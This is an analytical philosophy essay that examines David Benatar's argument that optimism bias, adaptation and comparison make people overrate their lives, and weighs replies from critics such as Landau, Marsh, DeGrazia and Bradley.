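# Benatar's argument that optimism bias hides how bad human lives are

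## What Benatar argues and how it fits his case against having children

Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Its best-known living defender is David Benatar, a South African philosopher at the University of Cape Town, who set out his case in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues there that coming into existence is always a serious harm, that having children is always wrong, that it is wrong not to abort a foetus in the earlier stages of pregnancy, and that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. Benatar knows that nearly everyone disagrees, but he argues that their beliefs are unreliable and so cannot refute his conclusions.

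The antinatalism that has interested philosophers since the late 1990s opposes having children for the child's sake. According to Metz, in *Contemporary Anti-Natalism, Featuring Benatar’s Better Never to Have Been*, its distinctive claim is that would-be parents owe it to the person they would create not to create that person. There are many other reasons to oppose having children, such as overpopulation, and Benatar himself has pointed to how destructive humans are as a species.

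Benatar has two arguments that coming into existence harms the child. The asymmetry argument relies on a difference in value between absent pain and absent pleasure, and its conclusion would hold no matter how pleasant the life was. The quality-of-life argument, in the book's third chapter, is that human lives are much worse than the people living them think, and that coming into existence is therefore a serious harm. Researchers can test the claims about human psychology that this second argument relies on, but not its claims about what makes a life good.

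### The quality-of-life argument in three steps

In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar replied to critics who had met at a conference in Johannesburg and summarized the argument in three steps.

Benatar's first claim is that self-assessments, people's own judgements of how well their lives are going, are extremely unreliable. He gives three causes. The first is the Pollyanna principle, which he also calls optimism bias: people recall, expect and report good things more readily than bad ones. The second is adaptation, in which felt or reported well-being returns towards its earlier level after a lasting change in circumstances, so someone who has lost a great deal may soon report a life about as good as before. The third is comparison. People judge their lives against other people's, which lets harms that everyone shares go unnoticed.

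The second step is that self-assessments miss so many bad things that lives must be much worse than people think, bad enough to make starting one a significant harm. The third step is that, even if the first two fail, parents impose a risk of terrible suffering on someone who had no say.

Benatar never lists his premises one by one. Pearson, in *Child-focused Arguments Against Procreation*, a master's thesis at Central European University, reconstructs the argument from three: it is wrong to create a person who is likely to have a bad life; all lives go badly; and if all lives go badly, any new person is likely to have a bad one. That is valid, but it packs most of what people disagree about into the middle premise. A longer version separates the claims that evidence could settle from the claims about value:

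1. Empirical: optimism bias, adaptation and comparison shape self-assessments and, on balance, make them too favourable.
2. Evaluative: how well a life goes for someone can differ from how well that person judges it to go.
3. From 1 and 2: a favourable self-assessment is weak evidence that a life is good.
4. Empirical: every human life contains a great deal of pain, frustration and loss that self-assessments leave out.
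5. Evaluative: on any plausible theory of well-being, a life with that much pain, frustration and loss in it is very bad.
6. From 4 and 5: all human lives are very bad.
7. Evaluative: it is wrong to start a very bad life.
8. From 6 and 7: it is wrong to have children.
9. Empirical: even if 6 is false, every child faces a substantial risk of grave suffering.
10. Evaluative: it is wrong to impose a risk like that on someone who has not agreed to it.
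11. From 9 and 10: it is wrong to have children, even if most lives are good.

Premises 1 to 3 only remove the main evidence that lives are good, which is that most people say they are happy. They don't show how good lives actually are. Similarly, learning that a bathroom scale reads two kilos light gives no reason to think its owner is overweight. Benatar grants a version of this point when he discusses suicide, saying that a person can overrate a life that is still good enough to continue. His pessimism therefore depends on premises 4 and 5, which need their own support.

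Pearson points out that the argument fails without premise 2, even though the premise looks too obvious to need stating. If well-being simply is a person's sober, considered verdict on their own life, that verdict can't be wrong. A teenager who shouts during a row that he wishes he had never been born is no counterexample, because what counts on this theory is what he thinks a few days later, when he has calmed down. Pearson doesn't endorse the theory, but objects that Benatar dismisses it in a footnote without giving an argument.

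He comes closer to giving one in 2012, in answer to the philosopher Saul Smilansky, who had likened reports of happiness to reports of pain. Benatar replies that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain now, but that "happiness" in this debate means how well a life is going, and people can be mistaken about that. This seems right, and even someone who thinks that only feelings matter can accept it, because people can add up their feelings badly.

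### The asymmetry argument

Benatar's asymmetry argument doesn't depend on how lives actually go. He starts from four claims: pain is bad, pleasure is good, the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that good, and the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. He then compares a person's existing with that person's never existing. The person's pains are a disadvantage of existing, and their absence is an advantage of never existing. The person's pleasures are good for them, but they don't make existing better than never existing, because someone who never exists isn't deprived of them. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing, while existing has no advantage over never existing, so Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. He defends the four claims by arguing that they explain common attitudes. Most people think there is a duty not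 to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy. They also feel sad for distant strangers who suffer, but nobody mourns the happy people who could have lived on uninhabited islands.

Benatar accepts that, by his asymmetry argument, coming into existence is a harm even if the life is pure bliss except for a single pinprick. This example shows why he needs a second argument. Hallich (2022), in a qualified defence titled *David Benatarʼs Argument from Asymmetry*, notes that accepting the asymmetry argument leaves open whether the harm is minor or grave. Benatar agrees, and wrote in 2012 that the argument by itself is "insufficient to yield the anti-natalist conclusion" because it does not show how great the harm is.

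Benatar uses the quality-of-life argument partly to establish that magnitude. He also offers it as a separate argument that coming into existence is a harm, and a reader could accept it while rejecting the asymmetry altogether. He objects when Skott Brill, another of the critics he answers in 2012, treats it as only a fallback.

### Bradley's objection

Benatar remarked in 2012 that the asymmetry argument had drawn more response than any other argument in the book. One of the sharpest responses was Ben Bradley's note *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness* (2010). Bradley attacks the asymmetry argument, not the quality-of-life argument, and does not discuss bias or how good or bad human lives are.

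Benatar holds that X's pleasure is good, that its absence is not good if X never exists, and that the pleasure is still no better than its absence. Bradley argues that this is incoherent under both standard ways of defining "good" in terms of "better". On the first, a state of affairs is good if and only if it is better than its negation, so X's pleasure is better than its absence, which contradicts Benatar. On the second, a state of affairs is good if it is better than some indifferent one. Logicians have derived from this definition that anything good is better than anything that is not good, which also contradicts him. Bradley concludes that existing is better than never existing in one way and worse in another, and that a life with more good than bad in it is worth starting.

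In *Still Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2012) answers Bradley and seven other critics. His reply to Brill, who had raised a closely related objection, shows how he resists Bradley's. "Pleasure is intrinsically good" could mean that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. Benatar accepts only the first claim. He asks the reader to imagine "shmersons", creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. Shmersons do not exist, and it seems bizarre to think that things are worse because their pleasure is missing.

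The example is somewhat persuasive, but it also threatens the other half of the asymmetry. If the absence of pleasure is no loss when a creature never exists, why is the absence of pain a gain? Benatar answers by judging the absence of pain by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But that person would also have had an interest in pleasure, and Benatar needs an independent reason to leave that interest out of the comparison.

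Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts that the asymmetry exists but denies that this makes it better never to have been.

### Why the weight shifts to the quality of life

If Bradley is right, whether a life is worth starting depends on the balance of good and bad in it. An antinatalist who argues from harm to the child then has to show that the bad outweighs the good in all lives, or nearly all. (The argument from risk, in premises 9 to 11, is the exception.) This is much harder than what the quality-of-life argument had to show with the asymmetry in place. If any pain at all makes coming into existence a harm, that argument only needs to show that the harm is large. Without the asymmetry, showing that lives are much worse than people think is not enough, because they could still be good on balance.

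Even if the asymmetry argument shows that people are worse off for existing, it doesn't show that their parents wronged them. Parents often leave their children worse off than they could have been, for example by moving to another city for a job, and few people think this wrongs the children as long as their lives are decent. Benatar therefore also needs claims about how bad a child's life is and how good a life the child was entitled to, which the asymmetry argument doesn't provide.

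Some critics conclude that pessimism about the quality of life is the core of Benatar's view. They argue that the asymmetry argument cannot establish antinatalism without the quality-of-life argument, and that the asymmetry is unnecessary if the quality-of-life argument succeeds. The second claim is slightly too strong, since only the asymmetry could show that an almost painless life harms the person who lives it. But nobody has such a life, so for practical purposes the critics seem right.

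### Well-being, and lives worth starting or continuing

Well-being is how good a life is for the person living it, as opposed to how useful or admirable it is. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonistic theories count only mental states. Pleasure, including joy and interest, makes a life better, and pain, including grief and fear, makes it worse. Desire-fulfilment theories count whether people get what they want, or what they would want under idealised conditions. Objective-list theories count certain things as good for people in their own right, typically including knowledge, health and the appreciation of beauty.

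A botanist might spend ten cold, miserable years on a catalogue of mosses and finish it. A hedonist must count the decade as bad for her, unless the catalogue brings her a lot of pleasure later. A desire-fulfilment theorist can say the decade went well if she wanted to finish the catalogue more than she wanted to be comfortable. An objective-list theorist counts the knowledge as good for her, however she felt at the time.

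Benatar doesn't choose between the three theories. As Sušnik (2020) explains in *Why would very bad lives be worth continuing?*, Benatar holds that human lives turn out very bad on all of them. He more or less has to, since an opponent could otherwise adopt whichever theory gave a happier answer.

Calling a life good or bad, and not just better or worse than another, also requires a neutral level, the point on a scale of well-being at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On a hedonistic theory, a life spent entirely in dreamless sleep would be exactly neutral. It is much less clear where the neutral level falls on an objective list theory.

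Benatar thinks that "worth living" combines two questions, whether a life is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing. The natural assumption that lives above the neutral level are worth living and lives below it are not fails to separate them. A life is worth starting if it is good enough that bringing it into existence does not harm the person who lives it. A life already under way is worth continuing if going on with it is better for the person than ending it. For example, he holds that being born without a limb is enough to make a life not worth starting, though it gives nobody a reason to die.

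Benatar sets a higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one because people who already exist have an interest in continuing to exist, usually a strong one, which can outweigh a lot of harm. Someone who never exists has no such interest. He is prepared to say that only a perfect life would be no harm at all to start, though lives well short of perfect may still be worth continuing. Some lives are not worth continuing either, as when a terminal illness makes it rational to want to die.

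Philosophers disagree about whether Benatar can consistently hold one standard for starting a life and another for continuing it, but the distinction affects which evidence counts against him. Most people want to go on living, and few kill themselves. Those facts bear on whether lives are worth continuing, and Benatar often grants that they are. His view is harder to reconcile with the fact that most people, when asked, say their lives are good.

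## Whether people overrate their own lives

*Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) reports that 80% of respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers the world's most populous countries, described themselves as very or quite happy. Benatar does not dispute such figures, but argues that the Pollyanna principle, adaptation and comparison would lead people to give these answers even if their lives were bad. Whether he is right depends on the direction and size of each one's effect on self-assessments.

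### The Pollyanna principle

The Pollyanna principle, a tendency toward optimism, is named after the heroine of a children's novel who finds something to be glad about in every misfortune. In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar argues that it affects people's memories, their expectations and their reports about their present lives.

Benatar cites *The Pollyanna Principle* (1978), in which the psychologists Margaret Matlin and David Stang reviewed many studies, as evidence about memory. People asked to list events from throughout their lives listed many more pleasant events than unpleasant ones. If this is because memory is selective, people who judge their lives by what comes to mind would rate them too highly. But people would also list more pleasant events if their lives had mostly been pleasant. Matlin and Stang's finding that recall becomes more selective with delay is better evidence,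 because the events themselves don't change during the delay.

Benatar also cites *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), a review by psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown. They described three "positive illusions": people think too well of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. For example, people tend to overestimate their chances of finding a well-paid job and underestimate their chances of dying in a car accident. Both works review other people's experiments, and Benatar doesn't cite a figure from either for how much people overrate their lives.

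In the short essay *No life is good*, Benatar adds that most people think the quality of their lives is above average. At most half of a group can be above its median, so many people must be wrong about where they rank. They could still be right that their lives are good. Marsh (2014), in *Quality of Life Assessments, Cognitive Reliability, and Procreative Responsibility*, compares them to drivers. Many people are worse drivers than they think, but most of those who think they are great probably aren't horrible.

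The claim about present lives is the weakest part of the case. Benatar treats the fact that self-assessments cluster at the happy end of the scale as a sign of bias, but they would also cluster there if most people were happy. He therefore needs separate evidence that the reports are too high, and he argues that they respond weakly to things that ought to matter. Within a country, the poor say they are nearly as happy as the rich, and people's opinions of their own health predict their self-assessments better than their physical symptoms do. Diener and colleagues cite similar results. In the United States, income correlates with happiness at only 0.13, and across studies objective health correlates with it at 0.08 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These results could mean that people misjudge their lives, or that income and physical health contribute less to a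 good life than one would assume.

### Adaptation

Benatar argues that people's ratings of their own lives reflect recent changes in well-being better than its actual level, because people adjust their expectations after a loss and their ratings recover.

The ratings people give after adapting to a misfortune aren't obviously mistaken. Suppose a woman loses the use of her legs and her rating of her life falls from 8 out of 10 to 4, then recovers to 7 after two years. If her feelings have recovered too, the 7 is accurate on a hedonistic theory, but it is too high on an objective-list theory if she still lacks something that matters however she feels. If she still feels as bad as when she gave the 4 but has lowered her standard for a 7, the rating is too high. We can't tell these cases apart from the ratings alone. Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, notes that much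 of the research on adaptation measures feelings of happiness or contentment, which are different from judgements of how good one's life is.

*Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) made adaptation famous. It compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls and took significantly less pleasure in everyday events. Writers often add that the accident victims fully regained their happiness, usually within a year or so. Landau retells the study this way, and Marsh cites it for the claim that people often become happy again a year after becoming paraplegic.

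Brickman and his colleagues actually found that the accident victims were significantly less happy than the controls. Diener and colleagues recalculated the difference from the original data as about 0.75 standard deviations. If happiness follows a bell curve, the average victim was less happy than roughly three-quarters of the controls. Brickman's team also had no measurements of the victims from before their accidents, so they could not have observed a recovery.

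Later researchers followed the same people for years. Diener and colleagues describe several such panel studies, published between 2003 and 2005:

- Germans who married became happier for a short time and then, on average, returned to their earlier level.
- Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover most of their satisfaction with life, and even then the recovery was not quite complete.
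- People who lost their jobs or divorced reported long-lasting changes in life satisfaction.
- People who became disabled, whom the psychologist Richard Lucas tracked for an average of seven years before and seven years after, showed very little adaptation. Those with a certified disability of 100% ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level.

In a 17-year German study, 24% of respondents had a significantly different level of happiness in the last five years than in the first five.

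Benatar can accept most of this. He wrote in 2006 that researchers disagree about how much people adapt, and that ratings may recover only partly. In a passage from *The Human Predicament* (2017) that Landau quotes, Benatar says that some adaptation, sometimes significant, "is all that is required" to support the claim that self-assessments are unreliable. Landau objects that a judgement can be a good guide without being perfectly reliable. This seems right. The size of the effect also matters because adaptation can conceal less misfortune if people adapt to it less.

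Marsh points out that people adapt to good things as well as bad, so they may underrate what is good in their lives. The panel studies suggest that this could be the larger effect, since people adapted fully to marriage but only partly to widowhood and hardly at all to disability. Marriage alone is weak evidence for a general rule, though the lottery winners fit the same pattern. If the pattern is general, adaptation alone would tend to make self-assessments too low.

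### Comparison and the optimistic baseline

Benatar holds that people judge their lives mainly by comparing them with other people's. Everyone is tired and hungry for part of most days, so these discomforts don't make anyone's life look worse than a neighbour's. If he is right, self-assessments are a poor guide to how good people's lives are, even though they indicate fairly well how those lives compare with others'.

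Comparison can also lower a self-assessment, because people compare themselves with those who are better off as well as those who are worse off. Benatar therefore says that only the Pollyanna principle always raises it. He argues that adaptation and comparison nevertheless start from an optimistic baseline and are influenced by the same bias, which, for example, makes people more prone to compare themselves with those who are worse off. In his view, the two effects either add to the overestimate or reduce it without removing it. Optimism might lead someone whose life is really at 0 to rate it +3, and envy of a richer neighbour might lower that rating to +2.

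The example works only because the optimism is larger than the envy, and Benatar doesn't measure either. There is good evidence that people's emotional baseline is positive, but not that they are mistaken about it. Diener and colleagues report that people had more positive than negative emotions in about three-quarters of the samples in one review, and conclude that people who adapt return to a mildly happy state. Benatar would say that they return to overestimating how good their lives are. He adds that evolution explains the optimism, since people who saw how bad life was would be less inclined to reproduce. But Diener and colleagues also have an evolutionary explanation, that positive moods encourage people to explore and pursue new goals. Natural selection could just as easily have favoured people who really do feel good.

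Landau argues that adaptation and comparison have conflicting effects. A lottery winner becomes richer than her neighbours and stays richer. If comparison determines how people rate their lives, her rating should rise and stay high, but if she adapts, it should fall back. This is a problem for Benatar's stronger statements, such as that comparison "determines" how people judge their lives. The two effects are compatible if both are partial, but then neither can explain much of a person's rating unless it is combined with the other or with optimism.

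### Students, Japan and the size of the bias

Trisel (2012), in *How Best to Prevent Future Persons From Suffering*, argues that the evidence for optimism bias comes largely from Western undergraduates. This matters because a bias that only some people have could not explain why nearly everyone reports a good life. The subjects of Matlin and Valerie Gawron's 1979 study of Pollyannaism were young, white, middle-class students from New York State. Trisel also cites the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who found that 67% of the American samples and 80% of the others in a leading psychology journal from 2003 to 2007 consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates. Researchers who compared Canadian and Japanese students concluded that self-enhancing biases might be specific to Western cultures. Other studies found that many Japanese students expect bad events to happen to them more than to other people.

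Benatar replies that Arnett's figures concern psychology in general, not research on optimism. Trisel quotes Taylor and Brown on the reliance on students, but they go on to say that all three illusions also appear outside colleges. Matlin and Stang found the same preference for pleasant memories among children and mill-workers, and knew of only one exception in normal populations. The Japanese studies tested expectations about the future, not memory or judgements of present well-being. These points answer the complaint about students well, but only partially answer the one about culture.

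Benatar's next reply is weaker. He says that even if some culture had no optimism bias, adaptation and comparison would still make its members' self-assessments unreliable. That may be true, but by his own account those two effects raise self-assessments overall only because optimism is already present. Without it, the errors could as easily make people underrate their lives. He also suggests that people free of all three influences might judge their lives unfavourably. Researchers could test this, and if such people rated their lives highly, it would count against him.

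Landau accepts that the bias exists but denies that it is large. He quotes Taylor and Brown, who later, in 1994, described the illusion of control as "a mild distortion" in areas where people do have some control. They explained that illusions stay modest because other people tolerate only modest ones. Landau concludes that someone who rates her life as excellent probably has a good or very good one. But Taylor and Brown were describing beliefs about control, oneself and the future. Friends and colleagues will soon correct a man who wrongly thinks he is a brilliant singer, but it is much less clear that anyone would correct him if he forgot how often he was bored, particularly if they had forgotten their own boredom.

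### Judging other people's lives

Landau also points out that the research concerns how people judge themselves, so even if nobody could assess their own life accurately, they might be able to assess someone else's. He considers the objection that people usually learn how someone else's life is going by asking them, and answers that outsiders can check many of the things Benatar discusses, such as health, knowledge and the chance of dying in a car accident.

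Asking outsiders to judge a life works well against people's bias in their own favour. A doctor can see that a patient is too confident about his heart. It works less well against the tendency to judge a life by comparing it with others, because the doctor shares her patient's idea of what is normal. If everyone overlooks tiredness and minor aches in their own lives, they will probably overlook them in other people's. Benatar makes a similar point about lists of objective goods, which he thinks people draw up with human limits in mind. Outsiders also have little access to passing moods, which matter a great deal on a hedonistic theory.

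### Feelings in the moment

In *My Argument Against Benatar*, the blogger persistentruminator objects that errors about the past and the future don't show that people are wrong about how they feel now. Remembering mostly good times may simply make people happier. When Smilansky made a similar argument, Benatar conceded that optimism can improve a life, but only to a limited extent. If a woman whose life is at +1 believes it is at +4, and the belief raises it to +2, she still overrates it by 2.

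Researchers can largely avoid the problem of memory by contacting people at random moments and asking how they feel. Marsh cites one such result from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, who wrote in 2007 about a study in which the average participant had negative emotions more than a third of the time. Haybron counts sadness, anger, fear, stress and exhaustion among these and thinks the figure is high for people who are supposed to be happy. The figure suggests that some cheerful self-assessments are too generous. But the average participant was still free of negative emotions nearly two-thirds of the time, and the figure doesn't measure how intense the emotions were.

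Benatar claims in *Better Never to Have Been* that nobody can be mistaken about whether their present mental state is positive or negative, so he has reason to welcome reports of how people feel in the moment. Haybron disagrees, arguing that people can fail to notice moods such as anxiety that still spoil an afternoon, so they may not know whether they are happy even at the time. Marsh finds this plausible and says that Benatar overestimates how well people can introspect.

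On Haybron's view, people may suffer without noticing it, even when they report how they feel at that moment. This seems to support Benatar, but people might also fail to notice that they are content. If they can be wrong about their present feelings in both directions, Benatar loses the only kind of report he treats as certain and gains no reason to think that people feel worse than they say.

### Why happier countries don't settle the question

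Smilansky argues that self-assessments can't be badly wrong, because people generally report more happiness in societies where we would expect them to be happier. The evidence for this pattern is strong. According to Diener and colleagues, researchers at *The Economist* explained 85% of the variation in well-being between countries using nine objective characteristics, including income per person, life expectancy, political stability and divorce rates.

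Benatar replies that we would see the same pattern if people everywhere overrated their lives. Their ratings would still rise and fall with their real conditions, but they would all be too high. For example, suppose that people in three countries rate their lives at +1, +3 and +5 on average, on a scale from -10 to +10 where 0 is neutral.

| Country | Average report | True level if people overrate by 2 | True level if people overrate by 4 |
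|---|---|---|---|
| Worst conditions | +1 | -1 | -3 |
| Middling conditions | +3 | +1 | -1 |
| Best conditions | +5 | +3 | +1 |

The ranking of the countries and the gaps between them are the same in every column, but the number of countries below neutral changes. None are below neutral if the reports are accurate, one is if people overrate their lives by 2, and two are if they overrate them by 4. Smilansky's evidence fits all three possibilities, so Benatar's reply succeeds. The reply also applies to the panel studies. When Lucas subtracted people's satisfaction after a disability from their satisfaction before it, any constant error in both ratings cancelled out. His results show that self-assessments respond to misfortune, but not that the ratings were at the right level to begin with.

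The reply also shows that people would have to overrate their lives by more than 5 points, a quarter of the scale, for all three countries to fall below neutral. An error of 1 or 2 points, which is closer to what Landau has in mind, would leave the two highest-rated countries above neutral.

The size of the error may also differ between societies. Benatar finds it surprising that people in the societies with the worst conditions report as much happiness as they do, which suggests that they overrate their lives more than others do. The true levels might then be -5, 0 and +4, with people overrating them by 6, 3 and 1. In that case, the people with the best lives would judge them most accurately, and Benatar would have the least reason to dismiss what they say.

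## Whether lives are bad once the bias is allowed for

In *No life is good* (Philosophy Press, 2011), Benatar concedes that people could exaggerate how good their lives are and still have good lives. He therefore needs a further argument that lives are bad.

Marsh explains why even a much stronger bias than psychologists have found would not be evidence that lives are bad. Suppose people would believe their lives were good even if their lives were terrible. Some cases make this easy to imagine. Bob Shoemaker, a prisoner of war in Vietnam for eight years, spent three of them in solitary confinement and was severely tortured, but later said he would not erase the experience if he could. Marsh compares the belief that one's life is good to the belief that one is not in the Matrix, the computer simulation in the film of that name. People inside the Matrix would still believe they were outside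 it, but it doesn't follow that anyone is inside it. Similarly, if people would call their lives good whatever their lives were like, what they say is not evidence either way.

Someone who distrusts self-assessments as much as Benatar does should conclude that he doesn't know how good people's lives are. Marsh asks why Benatar isn't a sceptic of this kind. To justify pessimism from the biases alone, Benatar would have to show that people overrate their lives so much that the lives they rate as good are actually bad. The research on optimism, adaptation and comparison doesn't show an error that large or establish where the line between good and bad lives falls.

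### Finding the neutral level

Standard surveys of life satisfaction don't establish which score is neutral, meaning that the life is neither good nor bad. On the Satisfaction With Life Scale, which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985, people rate how far they agree with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal", and another is that they would change almost nothing if they could live their lives over. The neutral level may not be the midpoint, 4, because a man whose life is far from his ideal, and who would change a lot of it, could score below 4 and still have a good life. If the neutral level is well below 4, people would have to be overrating their lives by more than if it were 4 for those lives to be bad.

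The neutral level may also move, because people can change their standards after a misfortune. Marsh repeats an example of Haybron's in which someone who rates her life at 6 out of 7 becomes seriously ill and ends up more satisfied than before, although her well-being has fallen.

Researchers could instead ask people which point on a scale stands for a life that is neither good nor bad. They could also contact people at random moments and ask whether they would skip the present hour. Benatar would have reasons to distrust both methods. Someone who thinks of daily tiredness as normal will probably not count it against a life when deciding where the neutral point is. And Benatar thinks that evolution has made people cling to life, so they might refuse to skip even an unpleasant hour. People may also refuse for more ordinary reasons. A father sitting up with a sick child, for example, may be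 miserable but still want to be there.

Benatar argues that, on every major theory of well-being, lives contain too little of the good and too much of the bad. He doesn't try to put a number on the neutral level.

### Pleasure and pain

Benatar holds that even the best lives contain much more pain than pleasure. The most intense pleasures, such as those of sex and food, are brief, while the worst pains can last. Chronic pain is common, but he says there is no such thing as chronic pleasure. The worst pains are also worse than the best pleasures are good, since almost nobody would accept an hour of the worst possible pain in exchange for an hour of the greatest possible pleasure. Harm also comes faster than benefit. A stroke can quickly destroy a lifetime of learning, but nobody can gain that much knowledge as quickly.

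Landau accepts all of this but rejects the conclusion, because the asymmetry shows how bad an hour of pain is compared with an hour of pleasure, but not how many hours of each a life contains. He imagines a woman, Anna, with many powerful pleasures and only a few weak, brief pains. Even if each hour of her pain counts five times as much as an hour of pleasure, her life is good on balance as long as she has more than five hours of pleasure for every hour of pain.

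Landau thinks that many people, at least in industrialised countries, are what he calls "good lifers", with lives somewhat like Anna's. They have close relationships, interesting work, some financial security and no severe chronic pain, and they usually have a good background feeling even when nothing in particular is pleasing them. That feeling looks a lot like the chronic pleasure that Benatar says does not exist. One reader of the 2011 essay, who lives with chronic pain, made a similar point by asking whether Benatar had ever been in love.

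Landau's point about totals is correct, and Benatar accepts that the hour-for-hour trade shows only that the best pleasures don't offset the worst pains of similar length. It is less clear how many good lifers there are. If negative emotions take up about a third of someone's time, as in the study that Haybron discusses, and the rest is pleasant, pain would have to count only about twice as much as pleasure to cancel out the pleasure. That weighting isn't too high for agony, but it is for fatigue. Landau also relies on the common view of whose lives are good to identify good lifers, and Benatar distrusts that view. But Benatar's claim is about all lives, so a single good lifer would refute it.

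Benatar's other evidence about feelings is the large share of life that people spend tired, hungry, thirsty, too hot, too cold, bored, stressed or in need of a toilet. He asks how often anyone feels neither too hot nor too cold, but exactly right. DeGrazia (2010), in *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?*, answers that he doesn't know, because he usually isn't paying attention to how he feels physically. He says he feels fine much of the time, and that a person can feel fine despite mildly unpleasant sensations he doesn't care about. A dieter may even welcome hunger pangs. DeGrazia concludes that a plausible hedonism would be based on people's attitudes to their lives, perhaps their overall satisfaction, and that many lives would then be good.

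If a man absorbed in his work hasn't noticed that the room is slightly cold, a hedonist has little reason to rate his afternoon lower for such a mild sensation. Judging lives by overall satisfaction is more contentious, because Benatar thinks the biases inflate it. Readers who think that being satisfied with a life is what makes it good will accept this standard, but a hedonist who counts only how people feel from moment to moment can reject it.

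Trisel objects that pain and discomfort are useful. People born unable to feel pain often burn themselves or bite deep into their tongues, and many die in childhood because they don't notice injuries and illnesses. Thirst and the discomfort of a full bladder are warnings too. A painless warning wouldn't work as well, because many people would ignore a mild squeeze, and a pleasant sensation would encourage them to keep holding a hot pan.

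Benatar replies that useful pain still hurts. He adds that some pain has no use, such as the pain of terminal cancer, or of kidney stones before anyone could treat them, and that it would be much better if people could avoid injury without pain. This answers Trisel's objection. A vaccination that prevents a fatal disease is well worth a sore arm, but the sore arm is still bad. Trisel does show that removing pain from human lives, and changing nothing else, would make them worse.

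The two also disagree about how common serious pain is. Trisel cites a World Health Organization study in which 22% of primary care patients had persistent pain in the previous year, meaning pain most of the time for at least six months. He stresses the other 78%. Benatar points out that the figure covers only one year and that the risk over a lifetime must be much higher. That is true, although people who visit a doctor are probably in more pain than people who don't. Neither figure measures whether the patients' lives were bad overall.

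### Desires

Benatar thinks human lives go badly even if a good life is one in which people get what they want. Many desires are never fulfilled, and others are fulfilled only after a long wait. The satisfaction usually fades or gives way to a new desire, as when someone eats and is hungry again a few hours later. Marsh quotes a 2013 passage in which Benatar adds that billions of people want to be younger, cleverer, richer and better looking than they are.

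Marsh rewrites the passage as an optimist would. In his version, billions of people want to see their families, talk to their friends, listen to music and eat good meals, and they do. When one desire is satisfied they form others, and they satisfy most of those too. People also want to think about particular things and usually succeed, which alone might produce more satisfied desires than frustrated ones. Marsh thinks optimists and pessimists should be less confident because of how easy it is to write both versions, and he doesn't claim that the cheerful one is true.

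The two versions are possible partly because there is no obvious way to count desires. Landau's example is Thomas Edison, who is said to have failed more than nine thousand times before he made an effective battery. By a simple count, he had more than nine thousand frustrated desires and one fulfilled one, but it would be absurd to conclude that the project went badly for him. Landau and DeGrazia both argue that important desires should count for more than trivial ones. DeGrazia places a person's desires in a hierarchy, with aims such as raising a family or having a decent career near the top and the wish to be slightly warmer near the bottom. Someone who achieves the main aims can be doing well even if most of the small desires go unmet.

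Weighting desires by importance is a good reply to any argument from the number of unfulfilled desires. Benatar's point about waiting is also weaker than it looks. A student who wants to qualify as a doctor in six years doesn't have a frustrated desire in year three, because what she wants is not yet due. Hunger is different, since a hungry person wants food now. But weighting desires doesn't guarantee that lives will turn out to be good. Most people badly want to stay healthy and to keep the people they love, and everyone who lives long enough loses some of this.

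DeGrazia argues more generally that a person's valuing her life and projects helps to make them valuable for her. If so, there are limits to how wrong people can be about their own well-being. He accuses Benatar of "value theory paternalism" for overruling so many people's judgements, and says that only a compelling explanation of their error could justify this. Benatar's explanation accounts for some exaggeration, but not for an error as large as he alleges. So DeGrazia's demand is reasonable even for readers who doubt that valuing a life makes it better.

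### Knowledge, virtue and length of life

Benatar argues that lives are bad even on objective-list theories, because although many people have friends, knowledge and achievements, they have these goods only in small amounts. Humans know only a tiny fraction of what there is to know and perceive only a narrow range of colours and sounds, and even the best of them could be far more virtuous. He says that an eighty-year life ending in frailty is terrible compared with hundreds or thousands of years of youthful vigour. In his view, people overlook this because they choose lists of goods by which at least some humans can do well. He proposes judging lives *sub specie aeternitatis*, from the point of view of the universe.

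DeGrazia calls this a powerful argument but rejects the proposal. Any list has to adopt some perspective, and he thinks it must take account of the kind of creature it is for. Humans are social, pursue goals and enjoy beauty and fun, so deep relationships, accomplishment, autonomy, health and aesthetic enrichment are good for them. He doubts that a standard suited to no particular creature would be right for human lives, even if people could understand it.

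Benatar invents a species, *Homo infortunatus*, to show what is wrong with judging human lives by human standards. Its members have some pleasures but a great deal of pain. An optimist among them might say that their lives are good by the standards of their species, and that anyone with a much better life would not be one of them. This would not reassure anyone outside the species, which shows that a life isn't good just because it is good for its kind. But the example doesn't support judging lives against perfection, since we can see that these creatures are badly off just from how much pain they are in.

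Metz (2011), in *Are Lives Worth Creating?*, objects to judging lives from the point of view of the universe. He argues that human value judgements are a product of evolution, so they are very unlikely to reflect any such viewpoint. He adds that Benatar judges many things to be harmful or wrong without using it, and asks why Benatar can't judge how harmful they are in the same way. Benatar replies that Metz has misunderstood him. He says people already think that sickness, pain and frustration are bad and that understanding, vigour and a long life are good. In his account, people who take the wider view keep these values and only stop lowering their expectations to match what humans can get.

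This reply succeeds against Metz because it removes the need for any alien source of value, but it doesn't justify Benatar's conclusion. People who value understanding think more of it would be better, but they needn't think a modest amount is bad. Benatar needs some further reason to move from the first judgement to the second.

In Landau's example, the billionaire Warren Buffett is very close to the bottom of a scale from owning nothing to owning everything on Earth, but nobody would call him poor. The first units of many goods matter much more than later ones, so distance from the maximum is a poor measure of how well off someone is. Landau adds that people could compare themselves with the damned in Dante's *Inferno* as easily as with immortals. Benatar answers that even the cleverest people are nearer the bottom than the top of the scale of knowledge. Landau replies that good lifers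 are nearer the top of other scales, such as the one from extreme pain to extreme pleasure.

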